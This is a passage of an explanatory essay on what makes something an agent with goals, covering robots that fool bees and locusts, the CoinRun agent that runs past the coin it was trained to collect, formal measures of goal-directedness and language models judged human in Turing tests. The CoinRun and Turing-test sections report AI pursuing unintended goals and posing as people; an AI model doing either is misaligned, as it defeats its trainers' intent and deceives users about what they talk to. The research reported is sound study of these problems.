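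Some robots are meant to frighten the animal. Datteri describes an experiment in which a robotic gecko attacked some locusts only from the left and others only from the right. When it later attacked from the front, locusts trained with attacks from the left jumped to the right more often, and those trained with attacks from the right jumped to the left more often. The training did not affect which way they faced when keeping watch. The robot could not catch or digest a locust, but it acted enough like a predator to change how the locusts escaped.

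### Eight flights from a hive

The most elaborate deception involves honeybees. A forager that has found food runs forward across the vertical comb, waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. *Automatic detection and decoding of honey bee waggle dances* explains how to read this dance. The angle between the run and vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun's direction, as seen from the hive. Longer runs mean greater distances, and quicker returns mean better food. If nectar lies 40° to the right of the sun, the bee waggles 40° to the right of vertical.

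In *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model*, Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues (1992) describe experiments with a scented mechanical bee that danced. More bees then searched near the place it indicated. Michelsen told Discover that the bees would have paid the model little attention in the high season for nectar, when many live bees are dancing. A later team objected that the experimenters had put scent at the test places, had not filmed the bees in the hive and could not track their flights.

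*Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues, 2018) describes RoboBee, a piece of sponge wrapped in plastic, with a vibrating wing and a tube for drops of sugar water. The researchers trained bees to visit two feeders, A and B, each 200 metres from the hive, and then took the feeders away. The robot's dance indicated A, B or C, a place 30° from B that had never had a feeder. The researchers changed the angle of the dance every five minutes to allow for the sun's movement.

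Bees followed the robot 80 times for at least three runs, on 8 of the 13 days. They followed it for longer than they followed live dancers, 7.2 runs on average compared with 5.5, perhaps because fewer bees were competing for a place beside it. But on five days no bee followed it, and the researchers sometimes had to pause it because bees reacted with aversion. Only six of the followers wore tags. Radar tracked eight flights by four of them:

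| Bee and flight | Feeders she knew | Runs followed just before | Robot indicated | Where she flew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ng62 | A | 31 | B | B, then A |
| ng71 | B | 47 | C | between B and C, then B |
| ny18, first | A and B | a few, without real interest | A | B |
| ny18, second | A and B | 14 | A | A |
| ny18, third | A and B | 29 | B | B, then A |
| ny47, first | A | 3 | B | A |
| ny47, two later flights | A | 0 | B or C | A |

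Landgraf and colleagues call these numbers anecdotal, and the details support that description. They count ny47's first flight as a control, even though she had followed three runs. Bee ny18 already knew both feeders, so the dance could at most have affected which one she chose. According to *When do honeybee foragers rely on dances?*, dances also send bees back to familiar places, in which case their spatial information may matter little. The main evidence for the robot is ng62, who flew first to a feeder she had never used. The researchers also filmed in daylight, whereas bees normally follow dances in the dark.

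The 80 times bees followed the robot are good evidence that it gave the right cues, but the radar tracks are weak evidence that it recruited bees as a forager does. The robot could not find food, because it never left the hive and people set its directions.

### Where the dance gets its content

Suppose ng62 did fly to B because of the dance. To her, the dance meant there was food at B, and there wasn't any. By that standard, every dance the robot performed was false, though each one indicated exactly the place the researchers had chosen.

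The researchers could choose which place the robot's dance indicated, but not what its movements meant to the bees. Even if they had agreed that a run straight up should mean "away from the sun", the bees would still have flown towards the sun. The bees' flights therefore favour one interpretation of the dance, whereas nothing the AND/OR circuit did favoured one labelling over the other.

An angle and a duration could stand for any number of places, so the movement alone does not determine which place the dance indicates. Something has to convert the vertical into the direction of the sun. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Honeybees Use Dance Communication to Form Expectations of Landscape* (2025) reports that bees following a dance combine its direction and distance with what they remember of the landscape. The bee ng71 seems to have combined the dance with her memory in this way, since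 she headed between the place the robot indicated and the feeder she remembered.

A live dancer adjusts her dance to her followers. *Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability* (Steigman, 2026) reports experiments in which researchers controlled whether a dancer's followers found food. When advertising a new place, only dancers whose followers succeeded recruited more vigorously over time. UC San Diego's *Bee dancing is better with the right audience* (2026) describes another study, which found that a dancer's performance depends on her audience. RoboBee kept advertising an empty field whatever happened to its followers. Such adjustments help explain why live dances are usually reliable, but they can't be what gives a dance its content, because RoboBee's dance misled bees without them.

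Millikan's account of the beaver's tail slap fits the dance better. Bees fly where dances direct them because doing so led their ancestors to food. The dance's content therefore depends on what the followers' response evolved to do, not on what one follower does. Otherwise ny47 would have changed the dance's meaning by flying to A. The robot is part of this history because its makers copied its movements from recordings of live dancers. Its dance can therefore be false in the same way as a live bee's, even though the robot has never found food.

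### Is a fooled animal just one more observer?

Someone who agrees with Searle could reply that the meaning is still observer-relative, and that the observer is now a bee. This is partly right, because a machine can't recruit without animals to recruit, and which animals respond depends on them as well as on the machine. The biologist Gail Patricelli built a robotic female bowerbird that wild males courted, but she told Discover that her cat "just stared" at the robot.

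A bee cannot choose how to interpret the dance the way a traveller can choose to keep her watch on Tokyo time. The dance causes her response, as anyone with a radar can check. And if an animal's response settled what a machine was, no animal could ever be fooled by one. The robot gecko would have been a real predator because the locusts jumped. They were fooled because the gecko itself was unable to eat them.

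Some roles do consist largely of how other animals respond. The cockroach robots really were members of the group when choosing a shelter, because that kind of membership required only that they and the cockroaches influence each other.

It is also hard to tell what an animal takes a machine to be. *After 150 years of watching* (Abdai and Miklósi, 2022) discusses a task in which a subject looks for hidden food and can take hints from two people, only one of whom saw where it was hidden. Dogs choose the informed person's hint in roughly 65 to 75 per cent of trials. When people did the task, some explained their choice by what the other person knew, and others by cues such as a turn of the head. A dog's success does not show which method it used. Similarly, a dog can growl at AIBO without taking it for a dog, and we cannot ask the dog what it believed, as we could ask a person taken in by a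 chatbot.

### A Turing test for cells

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unknown partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In 2006, the chemist Leroy Cronin and his colleagues proposed a chemical version in which living cells would replace the judge. In 2017, Roberta Lentini, Sheref Mansy and their colleagues tried something similar with artificial cells that could detect signalling molecules from bacteria and respond by making and releasing one of their own. Under particular test conditions, these cells came close to imitating *Vibrio fischeri*, a marine bacterium.

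This success is evidence of a real capacity, because to pass the test an artificial cell had to detect one molecule and make another in response. It isn't evidence that the cell could grow or divide, because the test didn't require that. The red rod needed even less to succeed with gull chicks, because a rod can be red without doing anything.

Researchers could test a robotic bee in a comparable way. They would hide feeders in a field, keep the locations out of the robot's program and from its operators, and count how many recruited bees reached the feeders. A robot that could only dance would fail, except by chance. To succeed regularly, it would have to find the food itself or get the location from something that had found it.

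### If the experimenters went home

If the researchers left RoboBee running and went home, bees could still follow it and fly where it directed them. It needs bees to be a recruiter, but it doesn't need a human interpreter. With nobody correcting the angle of its dance, though, the place it indicated would move by about 50 metres an hour, because the sun's direction changes by about 15° an hour on average.

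Observers with different interests could agree on where the bees went but disagree on whether the dance had worked. If the bees flew to C, a researcher who wanted to see whether they would go there would say it had worked, while a beekeeper who wanted honey would say it hadn't. The colony's need for food sets another standard, which neither of them chose, and all the robot's dances failed to meet it.

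If lightning turned some scrap into an exact duplicate of RoboBee, the duplicate would recruit bees just as well. Its dance would resemble live dances only by coincidence, so under a strict etiological account, it might not count as a signal. But the bees would still have their own history, and a bee that followed the duplicate's dance to an empty field would be making the same mistake as ng62.

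## The trained agent that ran past the coin

RoboBee's makers chose every place its dance indicated. Engineers who use *reinforcement learning* have less direct control. They let a program act, give it a numerical reward when it does what they want, and adjust it so that it gets more reward. Researchers call such a program an *agent*, though the word doesn't imply that it has a mind. Even a well-trained agent may not pursue what its trainers rewarded, and a video game about a coin became the standard example of this.

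The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. The network saw only the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for each coin. Once it played well, they put the coin in random places it could reach. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

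Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place. If it had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability. The reward contained no mistake, since the trainers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that.

A character that runs through a whole level will often touch the coin by accident, wherever it is. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small gap may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, someone counting coins could easily conclude that the agent was looking for them.

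### The coin, the wall or just the right

In training, the coin always lay beside the wall that ends the level, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin, reach the wall or keep going right. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it, which ruled out the coin as its goal but not the other two.

To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

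| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect the coin | fits | does not fit | already ruled out |
| go where the coin used to be | fits | fits | does not fit |
| reach the end wall | fits | fits | does not fit |
| keep moving right | fits | fits | fits |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the agent "navigated to its original location instead", meaning the coin's. The passable wall counts against that description. The description better fits another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

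The agent's goal may not have been "keep moving right" either. The character always started on the left, so the agent may have learned to move away from the start. Mirror-image levels, where the character starts on the right, could distinguish these goals if the agent could still play in them. If it only jumped on the spot, neither goal would explain what it did, and there might be no fact about which one it had.

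Features other than position can also mislead. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether to follow colour or shape. People might well have guessed that shape mattered, because we think of a line as an object and yellow as just its colour.

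More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But trainers can vary only the features they think of. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour somewhere else, there is a possible agent that is highly capable, does perfectly in training and pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof does not show that training would produce this agent. Whether it would depends on which goals are easier for a network to learn, and running right is probably easier than finding a coin.

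Researchers want to predict such outcomes from the training alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this with agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### A reward of zero explains everything

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers start with an agent's behaviour and look for a reward that would explain it. If every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal, much as in McGregor and colleagues' case, where success is guaranteed whatever the system does. A zero reward is therefore consistent with the behaviour of the CoinRun agent, a mouse in a maze and a rock on a hillside. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this well-known difficulty to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng around 2000.

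Other rewards differ only in how we write them down. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare them to active and passive sentences that describe the same event. If we double every reward, or add five to the value of every final outcome, the agent's preferences stay the same. We can even add rewards along the way, as long as they cancel when the agent returns to where it started. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for docking will behave the same way if it also gains a point for each metre it moves towards the dock and loses one for each metre it moves away. But if it loses no points for moving away, its best policy is to drive back and forth forever.

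An agent that pursues the coin will sometimes act differently from one that pursues the wall. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction between ambiguity that comes from how we represent rewards and ambiguity that comes from a lack of experiments. No experiment could ever distinguish a reward from one twice as large, so that ambiguity is of the first kind. The ambiguity between the coin and the wall was of the second kind, and moving the coin was enough to resolve it.

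### Agent or device?

We might ask whether a system has a goal at all before asking which goal it has. Polani and Biehl (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, defined measures of how goal-directed something looks to a passive observer with a memory. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the question into a probability calculation.

Their observer compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a list of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and usually takes one of the best steps towards it. The observer gives the two kinds equal odds to begin with and then applies Bayes' theorem to the system's moves:

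P(agent, given the moves) = P(moves, if agent) / [P(moves, if agent) + P(moves, if device)]

The observer calculates P(moves, if agent) by averaging over every goal on a list and over how often the agent makes mistakes, and calculates P(moves, if device) by averaging over lists of reactions.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer considered only four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> possible lists of reactions.

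| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| went straight to the magenta balloon | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | about 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| ran in circles for 25 steps | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| moved at random for 100 steps | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the efficient trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been very unlikely to get there.

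The result depends heavily on the observer's lists. Orseau and colleagues count a triangle that follows the walls as a device, but they might have got another answer if "stay close to a wall" had been on the list of goals. The random triangle counts as a device only because the observer has no third option. They accept this and call the probability subjective, because it includes the observer's background knowledge and biases. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device with a planning program inside it, and the description would be longer only by the length of that program. Like Nozick's Martians, such an observer would have much less need to talk about goals.

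Even so, observers who use the same lists have to reach the same answer, and Langosco and colleagues used the method to make their own definition precise. They simulated a system that went to where its goal used to be, and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. For a system that knew only one path and wandered at random whenever it was off that path, the probability was 0.0674. The method can therefore distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence in a small grid. They did not attempt the calculation for CoinRun, because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

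### If its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against Orseau and colleagues' approach, which considers only what a system actually does.

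They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose three times in four and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, 0.3. Experimenters can change these conditions and give the mouse time to learn. If they put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if they leave the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that just has a habit of going right will keep going right in both cases.

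The thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most trained programs, which stop learning when training ends.

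For CoinRun, this means the system's goal is the coin if we include the training process, because when the trainers put coins elsewhere during training, the resulting agent went for them. If we consider only the trained network, it has no goal at all, because it would not adapt to coins in new places. Neither reading makes moving right the goal, even though that is the goal that predicts the network's behaviour.

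The test is therefore too demanding for the trained network, which does respond to its situation. When an enemy blocks its way, the network jumps and carries on to the right. It cannot learn that the controls have changed, but it can deal with an obstacle it has never met in that position. Kenton and colleagues are right that simple machines owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them, but the finished machine may still have some of its own.

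### A mouse that turns towards cheese nine times in ten

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a particular goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. The mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese nine times in ten. The calculation has three steps.

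1. **Turn the goal into a prediction.** Say that the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it −1. The mouse may be more or less reliable, so the prediction includes a number β for its reliability. It gives a probability of e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>) that the mouse will go towards the cheese. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is very large, it hardly ever makes a mistake.
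2. **Choose the β that predicts best.** For this mouse it is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.9.
3. **Compare the prediction with chance.** Take the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, average it over many trials, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

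0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and a mouse that succeeds eight times in ten, for which they get 0.19. That is 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| always | 1 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.53 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.28 |
| 5 times in 10 | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.53 |
| never | 1 |

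A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that neither result is likely to be an accident, and they mention that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative for mice that avoid cheese.

The score has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change it, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. The zero reward that fits every behaviour also scores zero, because it predicts only random choice. But the maximum score grows with the number of choices. A maze with ten left-or-right turns allows up to ten bits, so comparing scores from mazes of different sizes would be misleading.

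When we don't know the goal, we can try many and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid with a cliff, where they gradually enlarged the goal area. The score for reaching that area fell because more policies would have reached it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares. As in CoinRun, the best predictor of the agent's behaviour was a narrower goal than the one it had been rewarded for.

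The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Suppose an observer ignores the cheese and asks whether the mouse is trying to end up on the right. The cheese is on the right half the time, so the mouse goes right half the time and scores zero. But if we count a system's own actions as its goal, any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. We could say in the same way that a language model aims to produce exactly the text it produces, but we would learn nothing from that description.

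The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. In levels with the coin at the end, the CoinRun agent would score the same for reaching the coin as for reaching the end, because the two always happen together. The agent can reach one without the other only if somebody moves the coin.

### Language models that stop measuring

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the second of these. They define goal-directedness as

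(actual result − result of acting at random) / (result with full use of its skills − result of acting at random)

In one of their tasks, a language model gets up to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about a tenth of the block's height. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers also give it a single block and ask for its height. From its errors they calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the building task. Suppose that random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 cm on average, that the model's skill would allow 17 cm, and that it actually manages 16.5 cm. It has then gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random pairs, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as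 tall as its skill allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. Many models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The method is still useful, though the figures are out of date because much more capable models have appeared since then.

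The method assumes that the separate exercises cover every skill the task needs. But remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower may itself be a skill, and a model that lacks it would look unmotivated. The researchers also gave each model its goal in the prompt, so they tested how fully a model pursues a goal it has been given and could not have found an unintended goal like the CoinRun agent's.

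### Looking for the goal inside

If an agent's behaviour doesn't show which goal it has, it may help to look inside the agent. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which predicted how much reward was coming and so helped to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images. The predictions were highest at the end of a level, with no clear difference between images with and without a visible coin. When the end wall was passable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran on through it.

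The two parts had therefore learned different things. Someone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall. The researchers had to watch the agent move to find out what drove its behaviour, so internal evidence was useful here only alongside a behavioural test.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents that choose their moves with a decision tree, which a person can follow branch by branch. One agent had trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its tree showed that it had not learned to look for either. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The 2026 work calls this goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a failure of capability, since an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing anything.

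Others have trained a second program, called a *probe*, to recognise goals from a network's internal states. A probe by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera learned to tell networks trained with rare rewards from those trained with frequent ones, and they took rare rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who discuss this probe in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals leave such recognisable traces, because different networks can do the same thing in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Probes given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned.

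This is weak evidence that goals cannot be found inside a system. The networks sorted points into classes and did not act, so it is a stretch to say they had goals. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the fault may lie in the probes. The difference between the tasks was also real, since anyone could probably have found out which one a network had learned by testing it on points from each.

Their better argument concerns a mouse that looks for cheese but recognises it only as something yellow. Nothing in its head specifies cheese rather than yellow things, so we have to consider its surroundings too, as with the frog and the fly. They also cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked how far the animals had got through a task. A mouse may be able to reach its goal with only this record of progress and no representation of the goal itself, in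 which case a probe for the goal would find nothing.

### Velocity has a frame too

Each of these measures requires the observer to first choose something, such as a list of goals, a set of variables or a boundary around the system. Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame*, and argue that whether something is an agent always depends on one. They claim that each of the four conditions in a standard definition of agency depends on an arbitrary choice.

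- **Boundary.** An agent has to be distinct from its surroundings. But a person's stick may count as part of her or as part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it.
- **Source of action.** An agent has to act, and not merely be pushed. Kenton and colleagues' method can test for something like this, but whether it finds an agent can depend on which variables the researcher puts in the model.
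- **Goal.** An agent has to pursue something. But a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a principle that tells us which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent has to adjust what it does. The CoinRun network changes its moves when an enemy appears, but it never changes the rule that connects what it sees to what it does. It is adaptive if the former is enough.

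Abel and colleagues are right that we need to make these choices, but a thing can depend on a frame and still be real and measurable. Suppose a woman walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Velocity is still not a matter of opinion, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other.

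Measures of goal-directedness have no such conversion rule. If we know only that the mouse scores zero for ending up on the right, we cannot work out its score for reaching the cheese. But an observer with a full record of where the cheese was and which way the mouse went can calculate both scores, so two observers with that record could disagree only about which score to use.

Some choices of goal are plainly worse than others, whereas the train and the track are equally good frames for describing the woman's velocity. The zero reward and the rock's wish to be taken for a rock predict nothing. "It wants the coin" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour well until the coin moves, and then does much worse than "it keeps moving right". Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If that principle is sound, the choice is not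 arbitrary. Where we draw the boundary determines which system we are asking about. The network alone and the network with its training process are different systems, so it is no surprise that they have different goals.

The range of situations we test is still arbitrary. If every level has the coin at the end, the agent seems to want the coin as much as it wants to reach the end. If half the levels have the coin elsewhere, the score for the coin drops, and it drops further if they all do. No fact about the network determines which mixture of levels is right. People will choose the levels they expect the agent to meet or the ones they worry about.

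Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their objections apply only to MacDermott and colleagues' score. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse scores zero for pursuing cheese whatever it does, so a hungry mouse searching every corner gets the same score as one wandering about. This is a fair criticism of a score based on a single environment, but it doesn't show that the hungry mouse has no goal, because putting cheese in the maze would soon distinguish the two mice.

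They also ask how precise a goal is meant to be. A mouse that goes for cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. We can test these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else or delaying it. But we could draw endless distinctions, and we can't settle many of them from the mouse's behaviour. If the mouse has no preference between two brands of mozzarella, for example, neither brand is its goal. This limits how exactly we can describe a goal, but there can still be a fact about whether the mouse wants cheese or is merely turning right.

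Rajcic and Søgaard's hardest case for measurement has two mice competing for one piece of cheese. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. But a quantity can have a definite value even when it is impossible to calculate in practice, and they accept that failing to measure something does not show it is absent. They recommend putting systems in realistic simulations and watching how they behave. This is good advice, but it doesn't avoid frames, since somebody has to decide what to simulate and what to record. Their case shows that no single number measures how goal-directed a system is, but not that observers who ask the same question could reasonably get different answers.

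### The same network from two teams

A CoinRun program left running on a forgotten server would still jump over enemies, head right, and run through any wall it could pass. It would have this tendency even if nobody interpreted its behavior, and falling into the lava halfway would still thwart it. But running past the coin counts as a mistake only because the trainers wanted the program to get the coin.

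A player who wants to finish levels quickly would be happy with an agent that ignores coins. She and the trainers could use the same records and would make the same prediction about the next level, but they would disagree only about whether the agent was good.

Ordinary training could produce an exact duplicate of this agent with a different history. Suppose a second team trains a network on the same levels but gives the 10 points for reaching the last square before the wall, and regards the coin that always lies there as decoration. If both teams start with the same network and use the same random numbers, every reward will arrive at the same moment, and they will end up with identical networks. Orseau and colleagues would have to give the two networks the same probability of being agents, and MacDermott and colleagues would have to give them the same scores. Kenton and colleagues' test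 would distinguish them only if it included the training, because if the coins had been elsewhere during training, the first team's network would have learned to collect them and the second team's would not. If the coin is moved after training, both networks will run past it, but only the first team will need to fix this, because it wanted the coin collected.

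## The chatbot that seems to believe and want

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a chatbot can answer in fluent English when asked what it wants, which makes it much easier to credit with beliefs and wants. A modern chatbot uses a *large language model*, a neural network that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it calculates, normally stay the same while people use it.

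Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks a chatbot for the time. Some chatbots can get the current time, either because other software adds it to the text the network receives or because the network can request it. If she asks at five past two, such a chatbot replies "It is 14:05", and ten minutes later it would reply "It is 14:15".

Without a clock, the network gives each possible reply to the same question the same probability at nine in the morning as at nine at night. The chatbot may reply that it can't tell the time, or it may reply "It is 14:05" because sentences like that often follow such questions in the text it learned from. If this happens to be true, the woman is as lucky as someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment. If she writes "Good evening, what time is it?", a guess of eight o'clock is better than chance, but only because her greeting is a clue.

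"It is 14:05" means the same whether the chatbot reads a clock or guesses, because English speakers have settled what it means. Interpretation is therefore enough to give the reply content, but not to make the chatbot tell the time, since a reader can interpret the guess just as easily. On a historical account, a wrong answer from the chatbot with the clock is a malfunction, because engineers connected the clock to give users the right time. The guess is also a fault if the trainers wanted the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know. Bechtel's account applies to states that carry information and regulate something. It fits best if the chatbot also has to send a reminder at three, because the time from the clock then controls when it acts. On the organisational account, telling the time is not a function of either chatbot, because it does not help maintain the system.

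All of this would apply to a speaking clock on the telephone, but a speaking clock can't explain its answer, apologise for a mistake or claim it was trying to help, and nobody takes it for a person.

### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, measured how often people mistake language models for humans. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. A program passed if interrogators chose it as the person at least half the time. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part, and another 205 later played a fifteen-minute version.

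Some models were told only that they were in a Turing test. Others were also given a *persona*, which meant instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each model as the human.

| Model | No persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | not tested |
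| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent in the short games and 17 per cent in the long ones. GPT-4o, a far more capable program, scored only 21 per cent in the short games, so the test is a poor measure of ability. Interrogators tended to pick as human whoever made typing errors, didn't know something or wrote informally. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models can appear human but may be less good at working out how to do so.

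A Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt that last point. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write instructions for playing the machine's part. They used those instructions in every game, adding only a rule that each reply should be about as long as the person's. Players asked a person and the model questions in Finnish and saw both answers side by side.

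Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen had expected Finnish judges to do better than chance, but the model passed by the criterion they had set in advance, which was only that the verdicts should not differ significantly from chance. With so few verdicts, a modest ability to spot the model might not have shown up in the result.

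One judge asked what the respondents would tell their ten-year-old selves, and took a missing comma and colloquial word forms as signs of a person. Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories and feelings, or about the known weaknesses of language models, worked somewhat better. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a pass depends on the judges as well as the model, and that it shows the model can be taken for a member of a particular social world.

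As with the dogs that growled at AIBO, the fact that a machine fooled someone doesn't show that it is what she took it for. These models did show a real capacity, since they had to respond sensibly to questions that nobody had given them beforehand. But that doesn't settle whether they wanted to be taken for human.

### What Turing meant by his game

The figures of five minutes and 70 per cent, which people often cite as Turing's pass mark, come from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. Turing also did not claim that passing would prove that a machine thinks. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that he replaced an elusive question about thinking with a comparison that people could make by observation.

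*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing's imitation game was a thought experiment about learning. Turing was content to test machines at chess until critics dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. He then asked whether a machine could learn to converse well enough that ordinary people would mistake it for a human.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, wanted instead to know how little a program needed for people to credit it with intelligence. ELIZA learned nothing and used a script to turn people's remarks back on them, so if somebody asked it the time, it might reply "Why do you ask?" Weizenbaum called the program a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves thinks Turing would have excluded it, because Turing wanted a machine's human failings to result from learning. In 1951, Turing said that arranging a machine's education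 to produce an intended result would be almost like hiding a man inside it.

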